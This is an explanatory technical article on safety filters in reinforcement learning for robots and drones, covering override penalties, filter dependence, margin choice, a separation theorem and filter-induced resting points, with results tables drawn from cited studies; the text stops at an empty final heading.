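The third kind, a mask, shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range. If steering normally runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.4 and a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. No two proposals produce the same action, so there is no aliasing. But the version tested requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if a robot beside a wall could safely steer anywhere from −1 to 0.4, the mask would still confine it to −0.4 to 0.4. The mask did well on the pendulum and had mixed results on the quadrotor.

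Krasowski and colleagues also compared the four kinds of record. Whether the filter chose a replacement at random or picked the closest safe action, a penalty for each override gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. Agents trained with this penalty also outperformed the average agent trained without a filter. Recording the executed action helped when the filter picked the closest safe action and hurt when it picked a random one. The researchers suggest this is because a random replacement usually differs more from the action the policy proposed, so the policy is less likely to have chosen it.

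All of these filters either leave a proposal alone or intervene fully. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that most safety filters work this way, and that researchers have studied how filters detect danger much more than how they intervene.

### When an override penalty brings the caution back

An override penalty gives the flat curve a slope. In the cart example, proposing 1.0 m/s now earns less reward than proposing 0.5 m/s, which pushes the learner back towards the safe range. But a penalty for unsafe behaviour also made the robot stand still earlier.

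A perfect filter stops three in ten of the beginner's attempts to cross the corridor, and an attempt behind it is worth 7 on average. If the designer deducts P for every override, the value falls to 7 − 0.3P. It reaches zero when P is about 23, which is also the break-even penalty for real crashes. With an override penalty of 100, an attempt is worth −23 and the beginner stops trying, even though the filter would have prevented any crash.

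False alarms make this worse. Suppose the filter also stops one in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded. The skilled policy then gets across 88.2% of the time and is overridden 11.8% of the time. With an override penalty of 100, an attempt is worth 8.8 − 11.8 = −3, compared with 7.8 when there was no filter and the same penalty applied to real crashes. Because the penalty also applies to false alarms, the task policy now does better by staying put.

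The designer can set the override penalty more freely than a crash penalty, which has to be large enough to prevent crashes. The filter prevents crashes whatever the override penalty is. With P = 1, the beginner's attempt is worth 6.7, so the beginner keeps practising.

Hamilton and colleagues used a very light penalty for overrides in the docking task. The agent earned 1 point for docking and lost 0.001 for each overridden step, with a larger deduction for exceeding the maximum speed. In the two-dimensional version, with a filter that switched to a backup controller, these penalties cut the average number of overrides per episode from 242 to 1. The success rate rose from 85% to 88% in that version and from 60% to 94% in three dimensions.

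Markgraf and colleagues used a penalty equal to the squared size of the correction multiplied by a weight w, and tested a range of values for w. The table shows average returns with the filter in the environment and, in brackets, the average number of overrides.

| Task and method | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −12 (0) | −13 (0) | −29 (0) | −23 (0) | −45 (0) |
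| Pendulum, A2C | −177 (170) | −33 (1) | −25 (0) | −114 (51) | −156 (39) |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49 (194) | −50 (170) | −44 (64) | −43 (66) | −43 (46) |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66 (200) | −50 (162) | −53 (98) | −50 (64) | −52 (80) |
| Navigation, TD3 | −34 (84) | −34 (86) | −33 (80) | −39 (94) | −48 (97) |
| Navigation, A2C | −19 (57) | −22 (66) | −41 (97) | −50 (100) | −56 (100) |
| Building energy, TD3 | −16 (17) | −19 (3) | −20 (0) | −23 (0) | −21 (0) |
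| Building energy, A2C | −14 (17) | −14 (13) | −14 (7) | −14 (5) | −13 (2) |

Almost every penalty weight helped on the quadrotor. The drone's target position is well inside the safe set, so staying away from the limits and doing the task require much the same behaviour. This is also true of the balancing tasks Krasowski and colleagues used, so their favourable result may not carry over to tasks where the best route runs close to the limits.

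On the pendulum, the right penalty weight greatly improved A2C's results, but a weight of 2 lost most of the gain. TD3 trained without a penalty ended with a policy that triggered almost no overrides, so that policy would have incurred almost no penalty at any weight. The TD3 agents trained with a weight of 2 could have followed the same policy and scored far better than they did, so their poor returns came from a failure to learn rather than a sensible trade between reward and penalties.

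The building task looks more like a trade-off between overrides and return. With TD3, overrides fell from 17 to none, but the return was somewhat lower.

The penalty did the most harm in navigation. The shortest safe route runs right beside an obstacle, so the best action is often at the filter's limit. Aliasing does little harm there, so the penalty has little to repair, but it still lowers the value of every place where the agent expects corrections. It also pushes a partly random policy away from the limit, because about half of the policy's proposals will go over even if they are centered exactly on it. As the penalty weight rose to 2, A2C's average return fell from −19 to −56.

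Overrides also became more frequent, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. This may be partly because the penalty squares each correction, so small corrections add very little to it. A hundred corrections of 0.05 add only a quarter as much as a single correction of 1. A robot that hovers beside an obstacle and needs a slight nudge at every step would therefore incur little penalty while making no progress. The published averages do not show whether the robots stalled like this or took long detours.

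An override penalty is not always harmful when the route runs along the limit. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Federico Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without leaving that area. They trained PPO agents behind a predictive filter and started every training episode from a state the filter had certified as safe. The highest possible return was 250.

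| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

A thousandfold increase in the weight lowered the return by only about 5%. The drone earned reward at every step for being close to its moving target, so staying away to avoid corrections would have lost it most of its reward. In the navigation task, abandoning the task may have been easier.

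The returns in the second column differ little compared with the variation between runs, which was about 14 points either way. The filter's effect on safety during training is much clearer. Agents trained with it also flew more smoothly than those trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, because they no longer kept pushing against the limit. Each training step took about five times as long, but the agents needed far fewer steps to reach a good return.

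In flights with a real drone, the best agent trained behind the filter scored 316 out of 375. An agent trained with only a penalty for violations scored 312, and one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264. If crashes in training do not matter, using only a penalty works almost as well as training behind the filter, and it is simpler.

### Depending on the filter

When Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the return of policies trained with a light override penalty fell from over 210 to 31 or less (third column of the quadrotor table). These policies had learned to rely on the filter to correct proposals that would otherwise have sent the drone off course. Policies trained with heavier penalties kept the same return, but the drone still broke its limits. The researchers recommend leaving the filter on, in which case a light penalty is the better choice.

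Adding a filter after training can also hurt performance. The unpenalised agent in the first row had trained without the filter, and its return fell from 222 to 200 when the researchers switched the filter on. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses the same problem in robots whose models learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A filter's corrections can put such a robot in situations that none of the demonstrations covered, so the paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations.

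*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) avoids the mismatch between training and deployment by using the same filter in both. Its task policies compete in a touchdown game and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, which an opponent could exploit.

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest study of dependence on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, training algorithm and type of record, and tested every agent with the filter on and off. In the docking task, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s, under a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer.

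The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions. Two of the filters switched to a backup controller, and two made the smallest change to the action needed to keep it safe. In each pair, one filter used a safe set defined in advance and the other simulated the backup controller at each step.

| Filter | Violation penalty only, tested without filter | Trained with filter: on / off | Trained with filter and override penalty: on / off |
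|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, safe set in advance | 68% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Backup controller, simulated | 93% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Smallest change, safe set in advance | 69% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
| Smallest change, simulated | 76% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |

Without an override penalty, most of the agents came to depend on the filter. Those in the first row could still dock once the filter was off, but they did so unsafely, breaking the speed limits on an average of 155 steps per episode. With the penalty, the average was about one step.

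The agents in the second column trained without a filter and lost points for violating the limits. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that this simple method was consistently among the best, but they judged agents by their performance without a filter, which favours agents that never had one. With the filter left on, the agents trained behind a smallest-change filter docked more often, and they did not have to break any limits in training.

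The second column also shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. These agents trained without any of the four filters, so their results should be about the same in every row, yet they range from 68% to 93%. A difference of ten or even twenty points between two methods may therefore be due to chance, even when each figure is an average over ten agents.

In three dimensions, the smallest-change filter that simulated the backup controller overrode every step and made the task almost impossible. Agents trained with only a violation penalty docked in 80% of tests without this filter and in 3% with it. Agents trained behind the filter docked in at most 3% of tests with any kind of record. When a filter replaces every action, the task policy can't influence what happens, so it has nothing to learn from.

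The SAC agents hardly ever docked, whatever the filter or penalty. In two dimensions, those trained with a violation penalty typically used up all 1,000 steps without crashing or docking. Neither the filter nor the penalty can be the main cause of this apparent freezing, because SAC agents trained with neither also failed. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the task's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind. The SAC agents quickly settled on the highest-earning behaviour they could find, which did not include docking.

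### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues began their study after trying to reproduce published results. Using the original code, they found that many comparisons made the problem easier for the safe method. Some researchers started only the safe agents from favourable positions. Others let the ordinary agents continue after a crash, so those agents had to learn to recover from situations no real machine could recover from. Some tuned their own method's settings but left the other methods at their defaults. Many reported only a single training run. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

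In the quadrotor experiments, only the agents trained behind the filter started each episode from certified states. The unfiltered agents kept flying after violations, because ending their episodes early had stopped them from learning. Bejarano and colleagues tested each change separately and found that starting from safe states alone considerably improved the final return. They also evaluated all the agents from the same starting points. Their evidence that filters prevent violations in training is solid, but part of the faster learning comes from the choice of starting states.

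### Learning to do without the filter

Sometimes the filter cannot stay on after training, for example because it needs more computing power than the finished robot carries. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) developed the SAILR method for this situation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

SAILR compares the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action with that of the backup policy's choice. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes over and brings the agent to safety. In the training data, the episode ends at the override with a reward of −1, and the rescue is left out. The task policy therefore never learns to count on being rescued, and any standard training method can use the data.

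The reward for each ordinary step lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the penalty moderate. If crossing the corridor gives a total reward of 1, the beginner's attempt has an expected return of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it keeps attempting the crossing. A policy that the filter stopped in more than half of its attempts would still get a higher return by staying where it is.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the finished policy when it runs without the filter:

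shortfall in return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

probability of failure ≤ the backup policy's probability of failure + ε.

P is the probability that the filter would override the best policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the training method falls short of the best return in the modified task. Later failures count less toward the failure probability. The backup policy needs a low failure probability only from the starting state.

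The bound on failure is useful only if training comes very close to the best return. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so a method that came within 1 point of the best return would ordinarily have done very well. But with ε = 1, the bound allows any probability of failure up to 100%. The results in simulated robot tasks are more encouraging. SAILR had only a small fraction of the unsafe training runs of the methods it was compared with, and its finished policies performed well and ran safely without the filter.

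The bound on return depends on how strict the filter is. If the filter would override the best policy with 10% probability, the trained policy may earn up to 20 points less than the best one, even if training goes perfectly. The agent never sees the rewards that come after an override, so switching the filter off after training does not recover them. Wagener and colleagues suggest using data from training to refine the filter so that it blocks fewer of the best policy's actions.

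## Choosing how restrictive the filter should be

Engineers have to decide how pessimistic to make a filter's assumptions about the machine it protects. Suppose the corridor has a winding stretch 10 metres long, where the robot never has more than 0.25 metres of clear floor ahead. A robot moving at *v* m/s and braking at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so it can stop within *d* metres only if its speed is at most √(2*ad*) m/s.

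The robot's brakes can in fact slow it at 4 m/s². The table compares three filters, ignoring reaction time. The robot earns a reward of 10 at the end of the stretch, with a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second.

| Filter | Highest speed | Time to get through | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes braking of 4 m/s² | 1.41 m/s | 7.1 s | 4.9 |
| Assumes braking of 2 m/s² | 1 m/s | 10 s | 3.7 |
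| Keeps 0.3 m from every obstacle | 0 m/s | Never | 0 |

All three filters prevent collisions, but the third never lets the robot into the stretch. A filter that overestimates the brakes can allow a collision. If the filter assumed braking of 4 m/s² but the brakes could deliver only 2 m/s², a robot that started braking at 1.41 m/s, 0.25 metres from an obstacle, would hit it at 1 m/s.

The first filter allows everything that is safe, so it keeps the robot in the maximal safe set and no smaller one. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this set in a similar case. A cart must keep its position x between −1 and 1, and it can change its velocity v by at most 1 unit per second each second. The set contains every state in which x is within the limits and

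|x + v|v|/2| ≤ 1.

The expression inside the outer bars is the position where the cart would stop under full braking, so that position must also be within the limits.

### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues (October 2025, later in the 2026 IASEAI conference proceedings) prove what a task policy can achieve behind the least restrictive filter. Because an action may lead to different states by chance, they count it as safe only if all of those states are in the maximal safe set. Their perfect filter leaves every safe proposal unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with some safe action.

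The theorem has three parts. First, the agent never fails during training, whatever the task policy proposes. Second, a training method that is certain to converge in ordinary environments also converges with the filter in place. Third, if the trained policy comes within ε of the best return possible with the filter in place, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

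The third part has a short proof. The value V of a state under the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Behind the filter φ, the agent may propose any action, but the environment responds to φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

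φ maps each safe action to itself and each unsafe action to a safe one, so applying it to every action in state s gives exactly the set of safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal. An equation of this kind has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the best values are equal too.

For example, suppose driving fast is worth 12 but is unsafe, driving slowly is worth 8 and waiting is worth 0. If the filter replaces "fast" with "slow", the three proposals are worth 8, 8 and 0. If it replaces "fast" with "wait", they are worth 0, 8 and 0. The best proposal is worth 8 either way, so the choice of replacement doesn't affect the best achievable return. It can still affect how easily the agent learns.

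The proof assumes that every episode starts in a non-empty maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The learner must also meet the usual conditions for convergence, such as trying enough actions in enough states. Oh and colleagues mention methods with convergence proofs, including Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, but the neural networks that control most robots have no such guarantee.

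### What extra caution costs

The third part of the proof does not assume that the safe set is the largest one, so it also shows that training with a filter built on a smaller safe set can reach the best return among policies that stay in that set. The best policy overall may leave the smaller set, in which case the filter blocks it.

The difference between the two returns is how much the filter's restrictions lower the return. In the winding stretch, it is about 1.2 for the filter that underestimates braking strength and 4.9 for the one with the fixed margin. To reduce this difference, the engineers have to change the filter. Better training cannot reduce it, because the agent may already be following the best policy the filter allows.

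Even a perfect filter can leave the robot inactive. If no policy can cross the original corridor without some risk of a crash, the filter will keep the robot outside. The theorem then guarantees only that the robot does at least as well as other policies that never fail, which all stay outside too. The theorem does not apply if some risk is allowed.

Random disturbances raise the same difficulty. If the model allows a gust of any strength, however improbable, failure may be possible from every state. Engineers usually avoid this by assuming a limit on the disturbance, and that limit determines how cautious the filter is.

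The theorem also doesn't cover the speed of learning. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration" and therefore lack guarantees of optimality. Oh and colleagues answer this objection only for a perfect filter and a learner that is certain to converge. A real agent with limited training time may still explore badly.

### Testing the theorem

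Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car in *Safety Gymnasium*, with five random starting points for each method. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving fast along a circle and had to stay inside the wall.

Both filters used a learned fallback policy and a learned estimate of how safe each state was. The value filter used the estimate to judge each proposal. The rollout filter simulated each proposal, as Bastani's does, and approved it if the fallback could then bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps without a violation. The researchers compared the filters with CPO and with plain SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation.

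The rollout filter prevented every violation during task training. The value filter let some through because its estimate contained errors, but it still led to fewer violations than either method without a filter. On the Goal task, agents with either filter earned about as much reward as plain SAC. CPO earned much less within the 100,000 training steps, though it caught up with longer training. On the Circle task, agents with the rollout filter earned the most, and those with the value filter earned about as much as plain SAC.

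The Goal result fits the theorem, but it also shows that a filter was unnecessary for a good final return on that task. Ending the episode at a violation was enough for SAC to learn the task, although it had many violations during training. On the Circle task, plain SAC could in principle have learned the same safe driving as the filtered agent, so its lower return means it must have stopped short of the best policy. The result therefore doesn't show that a filter raises the best achievable return.

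The rollout filter's guarantee holds only if a stopped car stays safe. That is true here because pillars and walls don't move, but it isn't true of a driverless taxi stopped in an intersection. The violation counts also cover only the task policy's training. They leave out the fallback's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy received on the Goal task.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the theorem more closely, on a system simple enough that its best policy is known. A sliding mass had to stay within 1 unit of the centre but received more reward the closer it came to a point outside that limit. The table gives average results from safe starting states.

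| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, from exact analysis | −219.37 | 100% |
| Learner behind a filter based on the exact safe set | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learner behind FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learner behind a simplified barrier filter, low rate | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Learner behind a simplified barrier filter, high rate | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact safe set, the learner came within 0.03 of the best possible return. The simplified barrier filter used a model that left out the limit on acceleration, so neither of the two rates that the researchers report came close to the best safe behaviour. The low rate made the mass approach the boundary too slowly, which lowered the return by about 22 points, while the high rate let it go too fast to stop.

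### A perfect filter added too late

The theorem requires the task policy to train with the filter it will use later. Rao and colleagues tested what can happen when it doesn't, using the cart described above. They divided its positions and velocities into a fine grid and computed everything exactly, so neither learning errors nor an inaccurate filter could explain the results. The cart earned up to 1 point per step for approaching a target beyond the limit.

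Rao and colleagues first computed the value of each action without any safety constraint, then applied a perfect filter when the cart was running. When the cart took the safe action with the highest unconstrained value, its return fell short of the best safe return by 0.30 on average, a result they describe as near-optimal. When the filter switched to the safest available action instead, the average shortfall was 0.45 and the largest was 0.82. The filter allowed the best safe actions, but the unconstrained values ranked some of them wrongly because those values included future rewards that the filter would prevent.

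The loss can be much larger. In a task where a car drives in a circle, Zhang and colleagues trained FAITH's task policy with and without its filter. Without filtered training, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. Each average covers only three training runs, and the results without filtered training varied widely.

Rao and colleagues compared their method with a learned filter that intervened only at the last moment, using 11 simulated walking and balancing tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. The robot earned less reward with the filter than with their method on 10 of the tasks, and less than half as much on four. Their method trains a single policy for both safety and reward, with no separate filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the filter's caution and how much from the task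 policy.

### Finding the right margin

Engineers rarely know the maximal safe set exactly, so they add a margin and must choose its size. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of that choice on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk without any part of its body entering areas that represented people. The barrier filter treated the robot as a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres that could change its velocity instantly. At the strictest rate, 0, the robot could never move closer to a protected area. The researchers ran 4,096 episodes with each filter.

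| Filter | Average return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,428 | 804 |
| Barrier, rate 5 | 2,373 | 213 |
| Barrier, rate 1 | 2,362 | 12 |
| Barrier, rate 0.1 | 2,182 | 2 |
| Barrier, rate 0 | 2,094 | 2 |
| FAITH's learned filter | 2,365 | 2 |

Lowering the rate from 5 to 1 prevented 201 unsafe episodes and reduced the return by less than 1%. Lowering it to 0.1 prevented only ten more and reduced the return by about another 8%. Lowering it to 0 prevented no more and reduced the return by another 4%. An engineer who had tried only the two strictest settings might have concluded that safety near people necessarily makes this robot slow.

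FAITH's filter was as safe as the strictest barrier filters and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The reason may be a more accurate safe set, since the filter learned from the motion of the whole body. But FAITH's task policy had also trained with the filter active, while the barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without them, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

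In a second test, a push at the start of each episode sometimes made a violation hard or impossible to avoid. The theorem does not cover such starts. FAITH's filter then chooses the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, which here meant the smallest intrusion into the protected area. The robot learned to fall away from the person. It stayed out of the protected area in 38 more episodes than with the strictest barrier filter, but its average return was 80 instead of 116. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much damage a fall does, which the safety score did not include.

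The right margin also changes from task to task. Oh and colleagues ran their value filter with a range of thresholds and kept those that gave the highest return and the fewest violations. They chose 0.4 for the Goal task and 0.1 for the Circle task, with the same car in both. The search required running the car at thresholds that allowed violations, which is acceptable only in simulation. A safety critic's risk discount needs the same kind of tuning.

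Caution can even come from the scale of a number. Rao and colleagues' own method limits the value of each action to K times its estimated safety margin, so that safety outweighs reward near the boundary. They prove that a finite K costs no more than requiring the policy to keep a safety margin of

(2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)K),

where R is the largest reward per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this margin is about 0.1 for K = 1,000 and 0.005 for K = 20,000. In the cart test, the method matched the best safe return at K = 20,000 but fell short by 0.54 on average at 10,000 and by 5.61 at 1,000. The two lower settings lost more than adding a perfect filter to an unconstrained policy had. Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as is practical, but warn that very large values can make training numerically unstable.

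### Replacing worst cases with measurements

A filter built around a worst-case bound, such as the slipperiest floor a robot might encounter, keeps the robot safe there but slows it down on every other floor. Engineers can make the filter less cautious by measuring how the robot behaves. Oh and colleagues cite an early example from 2014, in which Akametalu and others treated the unknown part of a machine's motion as a disturbance, learned it from data with a Gaussian process, and relaxed the safety constraints based on what they learned.

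In the winding stretch, an engineer might start by assuming that the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². If repeated tests then show with high confidence that they deliver at least 3.2 m/s², the speed limit rises from 1 to 1.26 m/s. This recovers more than half the speed lost to the original assumption. The new bound is reliable only in conditions like those of the tests, so measurements from a dry floor would not justify it on a wet one.

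A filter can also adjust its margin while the robot moves. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) studied robots that could not directly observe their mass, friction and other physical properties, which changed from one episode to the next. They call their filter a shield, but it uses a learned model instead of a formal one.

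The model combines a fixed set of learned functions, and the program fits their weights to the robot's recent movements. If the floor becomes slippery, the weights change within the episode, so the network needs no retraining. The filter then sets its margin by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the size of past errors to bound the next one. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the basic method takes the 98th smallest error as its bound, Γ. Kwon and colleagues use a version that adjusts the bound as conditions change.

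The filter draws several candidate actions from the task policy, predicts the result of each and accepts those that satisfy

predicted distance to the nearest obstacle > danger distance + 2Γ.

The bound appears twice because the predictions of the robot's position and the obstacle's position may both be wrong. If Γ is 1 centimetre, the robot has to stay an extra 2 centimetres away from the obstacle. If its predictions get worse and Γ rises to 10 centimetres, the extra distance grows to 20 centimetres, which would use up most of the space in the winding stretch. When no candidate passes, the filter executes the one with the largest predicted distance.

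Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and ε is the share of steps at which no action passes the test. With δ = 2% and ε = 0, this still allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. If no action passes at one step in twenty, the limit rises to 6.9%. The proof requires the error bound to stay accurate, and gives no limit on ε. The filter also collects its first errors during the opening 100 steps of each episode, when it does not yet apply the margin.

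The researchers combined the filter with an extra training term that steers the task policy away from actions with high expected costs. The table shows results for a simple robot in four *Safety Gymnasium* tasks, averaged over three training runs. RCPO is the multiplier method they started from. The ranges cover four settings for the number of candidate actions.

| Task | RCPO: return | RCPO: violation rate | With training term: return | With training term: violation rate | With term and filter: return | With term and filter: violation rate |
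|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 16.4 | 2.50% | 15.9 | 2.37% | 12.8 to 16.4 | 1.96% to 2.34% |
| Button | 9.0 | 1.69% | 9.1 | 1.77% | 7.3 to 8.7 | 1.58% to 2.43% |
| Push | 0.12 | 0.63% | 0.33 | 0.82% | 0.03 to 0.36 | 0.51% to 0.90% |
| Circle | 30.8 | 2.47% | 25.0 | 1.55% | 26.8 to 30.0 | 1.38% to 2.16% |

Adding the filter to the training term lowered the violation rate in only 9 of the 16 combinations of task and setting. It consistently reduced violations on Goal, usually with some loss of reward, but on Circle it generally raised both the reward and the violation rate. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which widen the margin but can also make the filter rank the candidate actions wrongly, in which case the wider margin helps little.

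The researchers report that the combined method did better in tests with more extreme physical properties and additional obstacles, where it had one of the best balances of reward and safety. They gave the comparison methods an advantage by providing the hidden properties that the filter had to infer. The robot was close enough to a hazard to trigger the full check at 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. The check may approve the action, so this figure doesn't measure how cautious the filter is.

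### Enlarging the safe set from data

If a filter forbids speeds above 1 m/s, the robot can't collect the data that would show it could stop from 1.2 m/s. An overcautious safety critic causes the same problem. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, addresses this by exploring at the edge of what is already known to be safe. It limits the expected cost of each episode and chooses among whole policies instead of correcting individual actions.

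ActSafe starts with at least one policy that is known to be safe. It learns a range of plausible models of the environment, and allows another policy if its expected cost stays within the budget even under the worst of these models. At first, the agent ignores the task reward and follows the allowed policy whose results are most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of models, which lowers the worst-case costs and allows more policies. The agent then pursues the task reward within this larger set of policies.

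In the winding stretch, this would mean practising hard stops from 1 m/s, the highest speed the filter allows. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s², each stop takes 0.125 metres, half the filter's estimate. Once the data rule out weak brakes with enough confidence, the robot may try 1.1 m/s, then go faster as the evidence accumulates.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost budget. They also prove that, after enough exploration, the agent comes within a chosen error of the best policy it can reach through such safe enlargements. That policy may not be the best safe policy overall, because the agent cannot reach a better policy if every gradual route to it passes through policies that the method cannot certify as safe.

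The guarantee can require an enormous number of exploratory episodes. This number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. Halving the permitted error multiplies it by at least four. The proof also requires an environment that changes smoothly from state to state and an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

Ten exploratory episodes were enough for simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks. ActSafe incurred no safety costs on these tasks, while a version that relied on its average prediction did. However, ActSafe also ended with a lower task reward, so its caution still reduced reward even with a larger safe set.

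For robots that learned from camera images, an approximation based on several neural networks replaced the exact method. These agents had far fewer violations than agents trained with earlier methods, and received slightly less reward than the best of those. They first needed 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of all the data, during which violations were not counted.

Deliberate exploration mattered most when rewards were rare. On three tasks with no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did far better than an equally cautious agent that optimized only the task reward. That agent had little incentive to explore, so it learned little about the task or the limits of safety.

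Any filter that changes during training breaks one of the separation theorem's assumptions. Engineers can restore that assumption by freezing the filter once it stops improving and continuing to train the task policy behind it. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this with FAITH, training a new task policy from scratch behind the finished filter. The new policy scored 18.5 on the circle task, close to the 19.2 of the policy that had learned alongside the filter, and was just as safe.

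The starting point still matters, because a robot with a fixed margin of 0.3 metres never enters the winding stretch and so cannot collect the data that would show the margin is too large. The engineers would have to test its brakes elsewhere, such as in an empty hall, and shorten the margin before the robot could begin.

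## Testing whether the agent still freezes

A robot can stop permanently even if its safety filter never blocks a safe action and the robot has never been penalised. A task policy that heads straight for the goal is enough to cause this when an obstacle is in the way.

### At rest against a wall

Suppose the goal is 2 metres behind a flat wall. The robot starts 2 metres in front of the wall and 1 metre to the left of the goal. The wall ends half a metre to the left of the robot, so the robot can easily go round it.

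Let d be the distance to the wall and s the sideways distance to the point directly opposite the goal. The task policy drives towards the goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so it proposes a forward speed of 0.5(d + 2) and a sideways speed of 0.5s. A barrier filter, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, caps the forward speed at d metres per second and leaves the sideways speed alone. The cap is lower than the proposed speed from the first moment on, so the robot moves according to

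rate of change of d = −d

rate of change of s = −0.5s.

The solutions are d = 2e^(−t) and s = e^(−0.5t), and both shrink to zero.

| Time | Distance to wall | Sideways distance | Proposed forward speed | Allowed forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s | 2.00 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.27 m | 0.37 m | 1.14 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| 5 s | 0.01 m | 0.08 m | 1.01 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 10 s | 0.0001 m | 0.007 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.0001 m/s |

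After ten seconds the robot is almost touching the wall. The task policy still proposes 1 m/s forward, and the filter still removes it. If someone pushes the robot 20 centimetres sideways, it returns to within a centimetre of the same spot in six seconds. The robot would first have to move away from the point opposite the goal to get round the wall, but the task policy never proposes that move.

The filter is not overcautious here, because driving on would cause a crash and a higher cap would only make the robot reach the wall sooner.

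### Where resting points occur

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where a filtered system can come to rest short of its goal. For a robot that sets its own velocity, behind a filter that makes the smallest possible change, a point x is a resting point when

h(x) = 0 and proposed velocity = −c × (slope of h at x), with c > 0.

The barrier function h is zero on the edge of the safe set, and its slope there points directly away from the obstacle. The robot can therefore come to rest wherever it touches an obstacle and the task policy drives it straight into that obstacle. These points are the same for every valid barrier function and rate, so loosening the filter does not remove them.

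Whether a robot that starts nearby ends up at such a point depends on its stability. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied controllers that obey a barrier condition while reducing V, a measure of how far the system is from its goal. At a resting point, the slope of V is c times the slope of h. For a robot that sets its own velocity, they prove that the point is stable if

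H_V − cH_h > 0,

where the matrices H_V and H_h describe how the two functions curve. With a flat wall, H_h is zero, so any bowl-shaped V makes the resting point stable.

A round obstacle curves away from the robot, so the robot may slide off it. In Reis and colleagues' example, the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre is 3 units from the goal. V is ½(6x² + y²), where x is the sideways distance, so the controller corrects sideways errors much more strongly than forward ones. On the far side of the obstacle, c is 3, so the test along the edge gives 6 − 3 = 3 and the robot gets stuck, even if it starts well away from the obstacle. If V weighted both directions equally, the test would give 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot would slide round unless it started exactly on the line through the obstacle and the goal.

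Engineers cannot remove every resting point. Mestres and colleagues show that when a robot moves on a plane around a single obstacle, the number of resting points is normally odd, with one more unstable point than stable ones. The best possible result is one unstable point, because the slightest disturbance will move the robot away from it.

### Remedies and their limits

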